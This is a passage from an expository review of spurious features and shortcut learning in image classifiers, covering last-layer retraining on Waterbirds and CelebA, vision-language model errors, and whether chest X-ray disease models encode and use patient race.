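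Finally, the search finds only what the robust network has learned. An ordinary network could rely on fine patterns that robust training suppresses, and these would not appear among the 322. Some methods avoid this limitation by testing a network only through its inputs and outputs. One of them, *UNBOX* (2026), reports that water, waves or marine animals often trigger a "snorkel" prediction in a ResNet-50 when there is no snorkel.

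### Newer models on the same photographs

Dreyer and colleagues used 50 of the spurious features from Neuhaus and colleagues to test CLIP, which can classify a picture by comparing it with the text of each class name, without learning from ImageNet labels. Used this way, CLIP was less affected by spurious features than linear classifiers trained on its picture vectors. This also suggests that much of the problem comes from the labelled pictures. Longer class descriptions and standard phrases such as "an image of" helped with ambiguous class names, but made almost no difference to how much spurious features affected CLIP.

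Models that answer questions about pictures also have this fault. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked four such models whether the class object was present in the Spurious ImageNet photographs. LLaVA-v1.6 wrongly answered yes 12.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% for random ImageNet photographs. The rates for GPT-4o-mini were 3.2% and 0.3%. These rates aren't comparable with those of a classifier that must choose a class, because these models could answer no. In a separate search for misleading objects, a feeder made LLaVA report a bird more often than any other object did.

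Warning the models did not solve the problem. Telling LLaVA which object was most misleading lowered its error rate only to 9.5%, and a general instruction to beware of misleading backgrounds raised it to 24.6%. The four models date from 2024, but Qwen3.5, from 2026, had similar trouble. With photographs chosen separately for the same 100 classes, it reported absent objects 18.8% of the time when a misleading object was present and 1.9% of the time when none was.

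*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) extended the search to 380 kinds of object, including the 100 classes from Spurious ImageNet. The method generated pictures that made a model detect an object where a separate object detector found none, then looked for similar real photographs. Across three models, this and a simpler text search produced about 950,000 photographs in more than 19,000 groups. In one group, a model called PaliGemma misidentified water cannons as fireboats, much as the ImageNet classifiers had done with jets of water. The connection was less obvious in other groups, such as photographs of beads in which PaliGemma wrongly detected a leopard.

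## Bird classifiers that rely on the background although they represent the bird

The photographs in Spurious ImageNet show that a feeder can trigger the label "hummingbird", but they can't show how well the same networks represent the bird, because they contain no hummingbirds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) examined this question with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell water birds from land birds. According to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), the training set has 3,498 land birds on land and 1,057 water birds on water, but only 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land.

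A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these pictures right. Researchers therefore report the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, called worst-group accuracy, which would be 0% for this classifier.

### Birds on plain grey

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of the dataset, starting from networks already trained on ImageNet. They tested each network on ordinary test pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

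| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row could have learned its task from the background alone, yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on such images. It did this with its original head, so that head does use the bird. On ordinary pictures, though, the background often influences the head's output more than the bird does.

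A low worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a network has learned the spurious association. The network in the last row was trained only on images with grey backgrounds, so it couldn't have learned to associate water with water birds, but its worst-group accuracy was still only 75.2% when the backgrounds were restored.

A network can also rely on the bird when its task is to name the background. When the researchers reversed the task in this way, making the bird the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary pictures and 93.1% on pictures with the birds removed.

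### One bird unit and one background unit

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a picture's logit is close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, so a model with two units is a reasonable simplification. In this model, the bird unit is 1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and the background unit is 1 for water, −1 for land and 0 for grey. The last two columns give the water-bird logit minus the land-bird logit for two heads, so a positive number means the prediction is "water bird".

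| Picture | Bird unit | Background unit | Old head: bird × 1, background × 2 | New head: bird × 2, background × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird on water | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Water bird on land | 1 | −1 | −1 (wrong) | 1.5 |
| Land bird on water | −1 | 1 | 1 (wrong) | −1.5 |
| Land bird on land | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2.5 |
| Water bird on grey | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both heads receive the same feature vectors, so the old head's mistakes come from its weights. The bird unit perfectly identifies a water bird on land, but someone who saw only the old head's answers might conclude that the network can't recognise it.

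Training can produce weights like the old head's even when the bird unit makes no mistakes. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, write the training loss of such a model as

−r log σ(c + s) − (1 − r) log σ(c − s)

where c is the weight of the wanted feature, s is the weight of the spurious one, r is the share of pictures in which the two agree, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a score into a probability. If c is 1 and r is 0.95, the loss is lowest when s is about 2.2. The extra confidence on 95% of the pictures outweighs the mistakes on the rest. If c grows to 4, the best s is about 1.5, which is too small to overturn the bird. And if r is 0.5, the best s is 0 whatever the value of c, so balanced data removes the incentive to use the background.

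### Retraining the head on balanced pictures

Kirichenko and colleagues applied this idea to real networks and called the method deep feature reweighting.

1. Train the whole network on the ordinary, unbalanced training set.
2. Freeze every layer up to the penultimate layer and discard the head.
3. Take a set of held-out pictures with known groups. Keep all those in the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others. For Waterbirds, this gives about 500 pictures.
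4. Compute the feature vectors and rescale each unit to have mean 0 and variance 1.
5. Train a new linear head on these vectors, with an absolute-value penalty like the one Wong and colleagues used for sparse heads. Choose the size of the penalty by worst-group accuracy on held-out pictures.
6. Repeat the last three steps with ten random selections and average the weights.

The new head is a linear probe for the type of bird, and it serves as the classifier. Using it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to reduce its loss on the worst group, reached 91.4%, but it requires a group label for every training picture. The penalty mattered because there are four times as many units as pictures. Without it, the new head scored 87.7%.

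The repair lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% (weighting each group by its share of the training set), because the background is a good clue wherever the usual pairing holds. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which blond men make up 1% of the training pictures, the same method raised worst-group accuracy at recognising blond hair from 46.9% to 88.3%.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigates why retraining helps. Some earlier work had reported gains even with unbalanced held-out data. In training runs of normal length, Hill and colleagues found little sign of their first suspected cause, neural collapse, in which the training pictures' feature vectors shrink towards their class averages. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority pictures from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training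 and for the retraining. The new head did clearly better only when its data were more balanced than the original training data. Its accuracy also correlated strongly with that of a whole network trained at the same ratio (above 0.9 on Waterbirds). Balance therefore explains most of the gain, and changing the head is usually enough to benefit from it.

### Bird features that came from ImageNet

The network can't have learned to recognise birds from the 500 balanced pictures alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on those pictures, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. The new head must use information already in the frozen features, but the network may have learned much of that information before it was trained on Waterbirds. The table compares the worst-group accuracy, in per cent, of networks with different training histories.

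| Training before the head was replaced | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds without the mismatched pictures | 31.9 | 89.9 |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7 |
| Waterbirds only | 6.9 | 53.9 |

With features from ImageNet alone, the new head reaches 88.7%, so the network had most of the bird information before training on Waterbirds. Without ImageNet pretraining, the new head does little better than chance. The Waterbirds result is therefore good evidence that a network can represent a bird and still misclassify it, but weak evidence that training on biased data *teaches* a network to represent the bird.

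Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the small size of Waterbirds, which has about 4,800 training pictures. Their results on the much larger CelebA dataset support that explanation. There, a network trained from scratch went from 39.8% to 85.0% with a new head, while features from ImageNet alone reached 73.1%.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet classifiers

The same treatment had smaller effects on an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues used ImageNet-9, which groups some of ImageNet's pictures into nine broad classes, and a mixed version that puts each object on a random background. A head trained on the original pictures classified 92% of objects correctly on black backgrounds and 86% on random ones. It named the background's class instead of the object's in 14.8% of the mixed pictures. A head trained on mixed pictures made this error in 11.2% of them, about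 a quarter less often.

ImageNet classifiers also tend to rely on texture. Researchers measure this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shape bias is the share of decisions that match the shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the head of a ResNet-50 on stylised ImageNet, whose pictures an algorithm has repainted to remove their normal texture, and compared it with networks whose layers had all been trained on such pictures.

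| What was trained | Pictures | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Ordinary | 21.4 | 76.0 |
| New head only | Stylised | 34.0 | 65.1 |
| New head only | Both | 30.6 | 74.5 |
| Whole network | Stylised | 81.4 | 60.3 |
| Whole network | Both | 34.7 | 74.6 |
| Whole network | Both, then ordinary | 20.5 | 76.8 |

A new head can make the classifier rely more on shape, so the original features contain shape information that the original head underweights. But no new head came near the 81.4% of a network trained entirely on stylised pictures, so the classifier's reliance on texture is partly due to its features.

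### When the cue always agrees with the label

Qiu and colleagues explain why a strong spurious cue can keep a network from learning the wanted feature. Suppose the background matches the bird in a fraction r of the pictures, and part of the network already uses the background as well as possible. That part gives the right answer a probability of r on matching pictures and 1 − r on the others, so the average remaining error is r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r, or 2r(1 − r). With no correlation, the error would be one half. The training signal for learning the bird is therefore 4r(1 − r) times as strong as it would be without the correlation, which is 19% when r is 0.95, 4% when r is 0.99 and zero when r is 1.

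In the experiments with artificial yes-or-no features, small networks learned the wanted feature at r = 0.99, but slowly. Simpler spurious features generally caused longer delays. The networks also retained the spurious feature after learning the wanted one, unless the correlation was weak.

Even after training on a perfect correlation, a network sometimes has features that a new head can use. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on coloured digits whose colour always matched the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 0%, and a new head raised it to 77.3%. They also joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of a coat or a dress, and a new head could again recover the clothing. However, a new head reached 92.1% accuracy on the same task with features from a network trained only on the digits, about the same as with features from the network trained on both. General-purpose image features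 may be enough for an easy distinction.

Shortcuts impair harder distinctions more. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) combined handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 pictures of cars, trucks, cats and dogs. In training, one digit appeared only with cars and cats, and the other only with trucks and dogs. The label depended on the picture, but the network could predict it by using the digit to choose a pair and then telling a vehicle from an animal.

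| Classifier | Accuracy on four classes (%) | Vehicle or animal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the digits | 49.24 | 96.83 |
| Same network, new head | 68.12 | 97.55 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10 pictures alone | 87.75 | 98.30 |

When the test mixed digits and pictures freely, the network labelled 99% of the dogs that came with the "cars and cats" digit as cats. The new head recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, reaching 68.12%. The network had learned to separate vehicles from animals because the digit couldn't, but it could mostly rely on the digit to separate cars from trucks and cats from dogs. A classifier that always separated vehicles from animals correctly and guessed the rest would score 50%, so the features held some, but far from all, of the finer information.

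The new head must also be trained on pictures that break the correlation. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds without mismatched pictures, they still used such pictures to retrain the head. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) considers the stricter case in which neither the network nor the head is trained on mismatched pictures. It omits head retraining from that comparison because earlier work had established that it fails. Even in this case, an additional stage of pre-training designed to make the features ignore backgrounds kept worst-group accuracy above 90%.

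### When the labels are noisier than the cue

A network may also learn the wanted feature poorly because that feature predicts the training labels less reliably than the spurious one. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse a two-layer linear network with unlimited training data. Let C be the variance of the noise in the labels given the wanted feature, and S the variance of the noise in the spurious feature given the label. Training loss is lowest when the network gives the wanted feature a share of the weight equal to

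α = S / (C + S)

and the spurious feature the remaining 1 − α.

If a single unit carries this mixture, a new head can rescale the unit but can't separate the two features. When C is 1 and S is 4, α is 0.8, and restoring the wanted feature to full weight leaves the spurious one with a weight of 0.25. When C is 4 and S is 1, α is 0.2, and the same correction gives the spurious feature a weight of 4. Ye and colleagues prove that if C is smaller than S, the error after retraining approaches at most 1 + C/S times the best possible error, or 1.25 times in the first example. If C is much larger than S, the error can stay far above the best possible however long training lasts.

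Waterbirds is a favourable case by the estimates of Ye and colleagues, who put its label noise at 0% and its background noise at 5%, although Hill and colleagues note that some of its labels are wrong. Ye and colleagues also added both kinds of noise in experiments with joined pictures. When the intended feature was the noisier one, a new head performed worse on features trained on the biased data than on the unchanged ImageNet features.

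### Units that mix the object and its background

Real networks have many units, so a new head could in principle give more weight to those that respond to the bird. Qiu and colleagues found that their small networks formed separate groups of neurons for the wanted and spurious features, and that retraining worked by lowering the weights on the spurious group. In image classifiers, they trained one head for each feature and found that few units had large weights in both heads.

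In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) found much more mixing. They joined digits to CIFAR-10 pictures, replaced one half of the image at a time, and measured how much each unit changed. Many units responded to both halves. This tests mixing more directly than comparing the weights of two heads, because a unit can respond to both features without being among the most useful for either.

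Chew and Wang trace the mixing largely to average pooling. Before pooling, individual positions in a feature map responded almost entirely to one half of the image or the other, and averaging merged them. The wanted half's share of the total effect on the output was 69.9% with the original head, 81.6% with a new head, and 95.2% when they also replaced the pooling step with one that learned which positions to weight. A network trained without the correlation reached 95.6%. The gains in accuracy were smaller. Across six datasets, the new pooling step raised accuracy on mismatched pictures by 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points over a new head alone, and it gave no clear benefit when the spurious feature was colour that covered the digit itself.

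### A good classifier with features that still allow the error

A network's outputs can also make its features seem better than they are. Deng, Lin and Yang (*BiasFlow*, 2026) took a network trained with Group DRO to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.3%. When they froze its features and trained a new head on the ordinary, biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% they got with features from ordinary training.

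A separate probe recovered whether the person was labelled male from the frozen features with 92.5% accuracy. As Deng and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the original head used that information, but anyone who reuses the features with a new head could bring the error back. Adding a training penalty that pulled the average feature vectors of men and women with the same hair label closer together raised the biased head's accuracy to 64.1% and lowered the probe's to 72.2%.

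## Chest X-ray models whose features reveal the patient's race

Medical classifiers encode some properties that nobody wants to influence a diagnosis. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from their scans. On chest X-rays, the networks achieved an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99, even at hospitals that had supplied no training data. By contrast, three radiologists asked to judge race from 480 chest X-rays did only slightly better than guessing in a study by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*.

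Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social category rather than a biological one, and they could not identify which image features revealed it. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and diagnoses with 0.61 at most. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, hardly affected the networks' performance. One ninth of the image was usually almost as informative as the whole, so cropping out a single region would not remove the information about race.

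### From recognising race to using it

Those networks were trained to predict race, but a hospital would use one trained to detect disease. Earlier studies had found that such models miss disease more often in Black patients. Gichoya and colleagues combined those findings with their own and concluded that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes" for different racial groups, though they did not measure any new disparities.

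According to Glocker and colleagues, part of the evidence came from a linear probe trained to predict race from the features of a network trained only to detect disease. This resembles last-layer retraining, except that the new layer predicts race instead of disease. The probe did better than chance, even when race and disease were only weakly correlated in the data. Gichoya and colleagues took this as a sign that disease models risk basing their decisions on race.

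Glocker and colleagues call the procedure the supervised prediction layer information test (SPLIT). They dispute the inference because the disease model's own prediction layer has different weights from the probe.

### Three ways for two tasks to share features

Glocker and colleagues distinguish three ways in which two tasks can be related. Suppose a disease model has two units, and let d be the average difference in their activations between two racial groups whose patients are equally ill. The disease score then differs between the groups by

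Σⱼ wⱼ dⱼ

where wⱼ is the disease head's weight for unit j. The probe needs only some difference in the activations, but the disease score changes only if the head's weights don't cancel that difference out.

| Relation between the tasks | Disease weights | Difference between groups | Race probe | Change in disease score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | Fails if the disease model never learns the second feature | 0 |
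| Same features, different weights | (1, 1) | (2, −2) | Succeeds | 0 |
| Same features, similar weights | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | Succeeds | 4 |

The second row is like the example of coloured shapes, with race irrelevant to the disease score. In the third row, anything that raises the race score also raises the disease score. Probing can't distinguish these two cases, because the probe's AUROC could be perfect in both.

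A probe that fails to predict race is more informative than one that succeeds. If race did shift the disease score, a probe with the disease head's weights would predict race at least slightly better than chance. Glocker and colleagues therefore regard a successful probe as necessary for showing that a model uses race, but not sufficient. They compare the probe to a medical test that detects every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

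### Probing networks that never learned about race

To test how much a positive probe result shows, Glocker and colleagues applied the probe to networks that could not have learned to use race. They took 127,118 chest X-rays of 42,884 patients from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. Of these scans, 78% were of White patients, 15% Asian and 7% Black. The architecture was DenseNet-121, which has 1,024 units in its penultimate layer. The table gives the probe's AUROC for telling each group from the other two.

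| What the frozen layers had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was never trained on X-rays, but a probe could predict race from its features about as well as from the disease model's. A network with random weights also preserved much of this information. The disease model had started from ImageNet weights, so training it to detect disease apparently added almost no information about race that a probe could find. The results for sex were similar, with AUROCs above 0.90 for all three trained networks.

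These controls undermine the claim that the disease model learned to recognise race. They don't show that its head makes no use of race, because a head can give weight to a feature that the earlier layers acquired for some other purpose. The network trained only on White patients is a better control for this, because race never varied in its training data and so neither its layers nor its head could have learned to use race to predict disease.

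Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, ran a similar comparison on mammograms. They trained networks to sort mammograms into four levels of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. They used images of Black women for one network, White women for another and both groups for a third, then probed each network for race.

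| Training data | Race probe, AUROC (%) | Density accuracy, Black women (%) | White women (%) | Asian women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women only | 80.8 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| White women only | 82.8 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| Both | 79.2 | 81.9 | 83.0 | 82.2 |

The only network trained on racially varied data had the lowest probe score. A network trained specifically to predict race reached 95.1%, so the density networks had discarded much of the information about race in the images.

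The networks' accuracy at predicting density is better evidence than the probe that they don't rely on race. A network that used race to predict density should do worse on a group it had never seen, but all three did about as well on Asian women, who were absent from every training set. However, race was a weak clue to density, so the networks had little to gain from using it. In the test data, 52% of White women's mammograms and 41% of Black women's were in the two densest categories.

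### Comparing similar patients

Since the probe can't answer the question, Glocker and colleagues also examined the disease model's errors. They used one threshold for all patients, chosen so that 20% of those without a condition would wrongly test positive for it. They focused on the labels "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) and "no finding" (a scan that looks normal). A false positive for "no finding" means that the model classified an ill patient as healthy.

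The racial groups in the original test set differed in more than race. Black patients, for example, were younger and fewer of them had an effusion. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test set, allowing repeats, so that the groups matched in size, age and rates of disease. Each cell in the table gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, in per cent.

| Label and test set | White | Asian | Black |
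|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, original | 79 / 20 | 80 / 20 | 84 / 23 |
| No finding, matched | 80 / 20 | 79 / 20 | 81 / 20 |
| Pleural effusion, original | 77 / 21 | 78 / 19 | 71 / 16 |
| Pleural effusion, matched | 78 / 21 | 80 / 21 | 72 / 18 |

For "no finding", matching removed the difference in false positives, so the gap probably came from the mix of patients. For effusion, the model still missed 28% of cases in Black patients and 22% in White patients. Its AUROC was 0.85 for Black patients, 0.87 for White patients and 0.88 for Asian patients.

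Glocker and colleagues also trained a model on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, and tested it on CheXpert. The gaps were much the same, which they interpret as a sign that the gaps come from the test patients rather than the model. This is weak evidence, because effusion was less common in Black patients in both collections (33% versus 41% of White patients' scans in CheXpert, and 16% versus 27% in MIMIC-CXR). A model trained on either collection could have learned to give Black patients lower effusion scores.

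Most of the original gaps were differences in error rates rather than in how well the model ranked patients. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found the same pattern in 117 chest X-ray models, each a linear head on frozen features. No model had a significant racial difference in AUROC within either of two hospitals. But at the shared threshold, 107 models had a significant racial difference in false positives in the Boston data, and 54 did in the Stanford data. In the median model, the group with the most false positives had 12 more per 100 healthy scans than the group with the fewest in Boston, and 6 more at Stanford.

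The pattern also held when the features came from a network with random weights, so a model can produce unequal error rates without layers that have learned about race. But Lotfinia and colleagues point out that their comparison doesn't identify the cause. The same pattern would appear if the head added a fixed amount to one group's scores, or if one group's patients without the disease more often had other conditions that resemble it.

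### Adding race labels and inspecting the features

Glocker and colleagues then trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together, using three heads on the same features. Adding race labels did not improve the network's diagnoses, as it might have if race helped to detect disease. The AUROC was 0.86 for both "no finding" and effusion, compared with 0.87 for the model trained on disease alone.

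One objection is that the disease model may already have extracted all the racial information it could use. Glocker and colleagues reply that a probe should then predict race from the model's features about as well as the three-headed network, which was trained to recognise race. The probe's average AUROC was about 0.17 lower. The disease model therefore does not recognise race as well as that network, but it could still use the weaker signal it has.

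Glocker and colleagues also ran PCA on the 1,024 features of scans from the matched test set, using 1,000 patients from each racial group. They compared the groups along the first four components and in the model's outputs. In the disease model, the first component separated healthy patients from those with an effusion, and plots showed no obvious grouping by race. In the three-headed network, sex dominated the first component, disease was clearest in the second, and race appeared mainly in the third and fourth. The racial groups didn't differ significantly along the disease component. They conclude that even this network, which encoded race strongly, kept race largely separate from disease.

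The relevant evidence is that disease and race varied mostly along different components. The right angle between those components adds nothing, because PCA always produces components at right angles. The heads can also use directions outside the first four components. The outputs reflect every direction the heads use, and they showed a less clean separation between disease and race. In both networks, the effusion scores of Black patients differed significantly from those of White and Asian patients, even though the groups matched in age and disease rates. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the disease model used race, but they did not rule out a weak effect.

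The same inspection gave a more worrying result for a foundation model, a general-purpose network whose features others can reuse. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied one trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. Along the first three components of its features, 10 of 12 comparisons by race or sex showed significant differences, compared with 4 of 12 for the CheXpert disease model. Heads trained on its features were less accurate overall. Their score for detecting effusion (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average over all groups. This model had both racial differences in the features that separate disease and larger gaps in performance, but comparing two models can't show that the differences caused the gaps.

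### Stronger encoding and larger gaps

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the condition, the training method and its settings, and the patient attribute that some of the methods tried to protect. They used linear probes to predict age, sex, race, or race and sex together from each network's features. They then measured the fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups in how often the network missed illness. For race, the groups were Black and White patients.

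Among networks that detected disease reasonably well, those that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps.

| Condition | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can encode an attribute without using it, but they interpret these correlations as a sign that models do use demographic shortcuts. Glocker and colleagues' controls don't contradict this, because they show that a single probe score is hard to interpret, and Yang and colleagues compared scores across networks. Still, some other property could explain the correlations. For example, settings that make a network extract more detail of every kind might both strengthen its encoding of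 race and change its error rates. Age is a special case because it affects both disease risk and how a healthy chest looks.

Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the information during training. One of their methods, DANN, adds a second head that tries to predict the attribute, and trains the earlier layers to make that head fail. An ordinary model for enlarged hearts had a 20-point gap in missed cases between the oldest and youngest adults. DANN and another method, GroupDRO, could close the gap while keeping a similar AUROC. But among models for "no finding", those with smaller gaps tended to have lower precision, and the reliability of their probabilities tended to differ more between groups.

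A small gap in Boston didn't guarantee a small gap elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race. In the latter case, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of condition and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

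Across 42 combinations of collection, condition and attribute, choosing the network whose features revealed the attribute least led to smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. DANN also had the smallest average gap of the six training methods. Probe scores are therefore useful for choosing between networks, whether or not they reveal how any one network works. The evidence about race is limited, though. Only one of the five outside collections, CheXpert, recorded race, so at most eight of the 42 combinations involve it.

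### Changing the encoding on purpose

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied how strongly a network encodes an attribute. They added a second head that predicts the attribute and multiplied its training signal by a chosen number before passing it to the earlier layers. A positive number makes these layers encode the attribute more strongly, and a negative one makes them encode it less. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, or 125 for every test. If unfairness rises and falls with the encoding, they conclude that the model is using a shortcut.

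For enlarged hearts in CheXpert, the networks that encoded race more strongly had more unequal error rates for Black and White patients, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Some networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate. This is better evidence that the networks use the encoded race information than a probe or a comparison of ready-made networks would provide, because the researchers changed the encoding themselves. However, the change affects all of training and may alter more than the encoding of race. The finding doesn't directly conflict with Glocker and colleagues' results on the same collection, which concerned other conditions.

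Brown and colleagues also found that the strength of encoding alone is a poor indicator of fairness. They trained networks to detect effusion using a balanced dataset, in which patients with and without effusion had the same age distribution, and a skewed version of it, in which patients with effusion were about 11 years older on average. Among networks that encoded age equally well, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the skewed data. A skin model encoded age strongly and was much worse at detecting acne in older patients, but changing the encoding had no significant effect on the disparity.

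In a more recent study, *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed race from the features themselves. They took frozen features from six networks and subtracted the part of each feature that a linear model could predict from race. They then trained a new disease head and measured how much its AUROC fell. They repeated this for 23 other attributes.

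| Attribute removed | Probe AUROC before removal | Average fall in disease AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to read from the features than race, but removing it reduced accuracy about 12 times as much. The loss depended mainly on how closely an attribute was associated with the condition. Removing race also barely changed the AUROC gap between the best- and worst-performing of four racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues conclude that encoding an attribute, relying on it and performing unequally across groups are three separate things.

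The table supports the first distinction well, at least for linear heads. The result for the racial gap is weaker, because AUROC within each group is the wrong measure for this test. Removing race subtracts the same vector from the features of every patient in a group. Unless the head is retrained, this shifts all their scores by the same amount, so their order and the group's AUROC can't change. Error rates at a fixed threshold can. For example, if healthy patients score 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 2, 3 and 4 in another, a threshold of 2.5 gives false positive rates of one third and two thirds, and subtracting 1 from the second group's scores makes the rates equal. Lotfinia and colleagues found racial differences in these error rates. They also found that, because a gap between the best and worst group can't be negative, chance alone would produce one of about 0.046 in the Boston data, so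 much of the 0.071 may be noise.

The subtraction also didn't remove all the information about race, since a small nonlinear network could still predict race from the altered features with an AUROC of 0.91. The remaining information doesn't affect a linear head much, but a hospital that retrained the earlier layers might make it available to the head again.

Researchers can also remove information from the images. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a disease model on frontal scans, using one scan per patient and randomly altering the images. A probe for race reached an AUROC of only 0.64 on test scans from the same hospital. They then trained the model on scans that showed only the lungs and the area around them. The table gives AUROCs at a second hospital.

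| Picture | Race probe | Disease | Average racial difference in disease AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scan | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Everything outside the lung area hidden | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Hiding the rest of the scan removed the most racial information, but it made the diagnoses worse and didn't reduce the difference between groups. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) likewise notes that removing demographic information doesn't guarantee fair behaviour.

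### A test that would show use

To test a disease model directly, researchers would change the racial information in its features, leave the head unchanged, and count the missed diagnoses in each group at the shared threshold. Because the head is linear, they could calculate the effect exactly. They would match patients by age, diagnosis and type of scan, find the average difference in features between two racial groups, and multiply it by the head's weights. Automated checks are a poor substitute. Three of the 13 shortcut-detection methods in *ShortKit-ML* raised a false alarm every time on data that contained no shortcut.

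Sutariya and Petersen note that the patient's position during the scan contributes a lot to how well networks can recognise race. A difference in features between racial groups may therefore partly reflect how staff took the scans or how ill the patients were, and a head that responds to this difference isn't necessarily responding to race. The labels may also be biased. If doctors had systematically missed a disease in one group, a model's correct detections would be counted as false positives, and changing the features would not reveal the mistake.

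## Naming single units, and checking the names against untrained networks

The chest X-ray studies started with a property, such as race, and searched the feature vector for it. Researchers can also start with a single unit and ask what it responds to. They usually want to give the unit a short name, such as "bird feeder" or "landing gear", because a list of units' contributions to a prediction means little without names.

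### From pictures to a name

The simplest way to name a unit is to run the network on a large collection of pictures, sort them by how strongly they activate the unit, and look for what the top pictures have in common. If nearly all of them show a bird feeder, the researcher calls the unit a feeder unit. The pictures that activate the unit least help too, because anything just as common in them is probably not what the unit responds to.

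The other method, feature visualisation, creates a picture instead of finding one. The computer starts with a random image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it. It repeats this hundreds of times. Extra constraints make the result easier for people to recognise. The people who solved the MNIST challenge used such pictures, as did Wong and colleagues in their study with crowd workers. An optimised picture should contain only what raises the activation, without the leaves and sky that also appear in a photograph of a feeder.

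Both methods name a unit based on its strongest activations. ImageNet has more than a million training pictures, and the ten that activate a unit most strongly reveal little about the thousands that activate it moderately.

### A score for 70 million units

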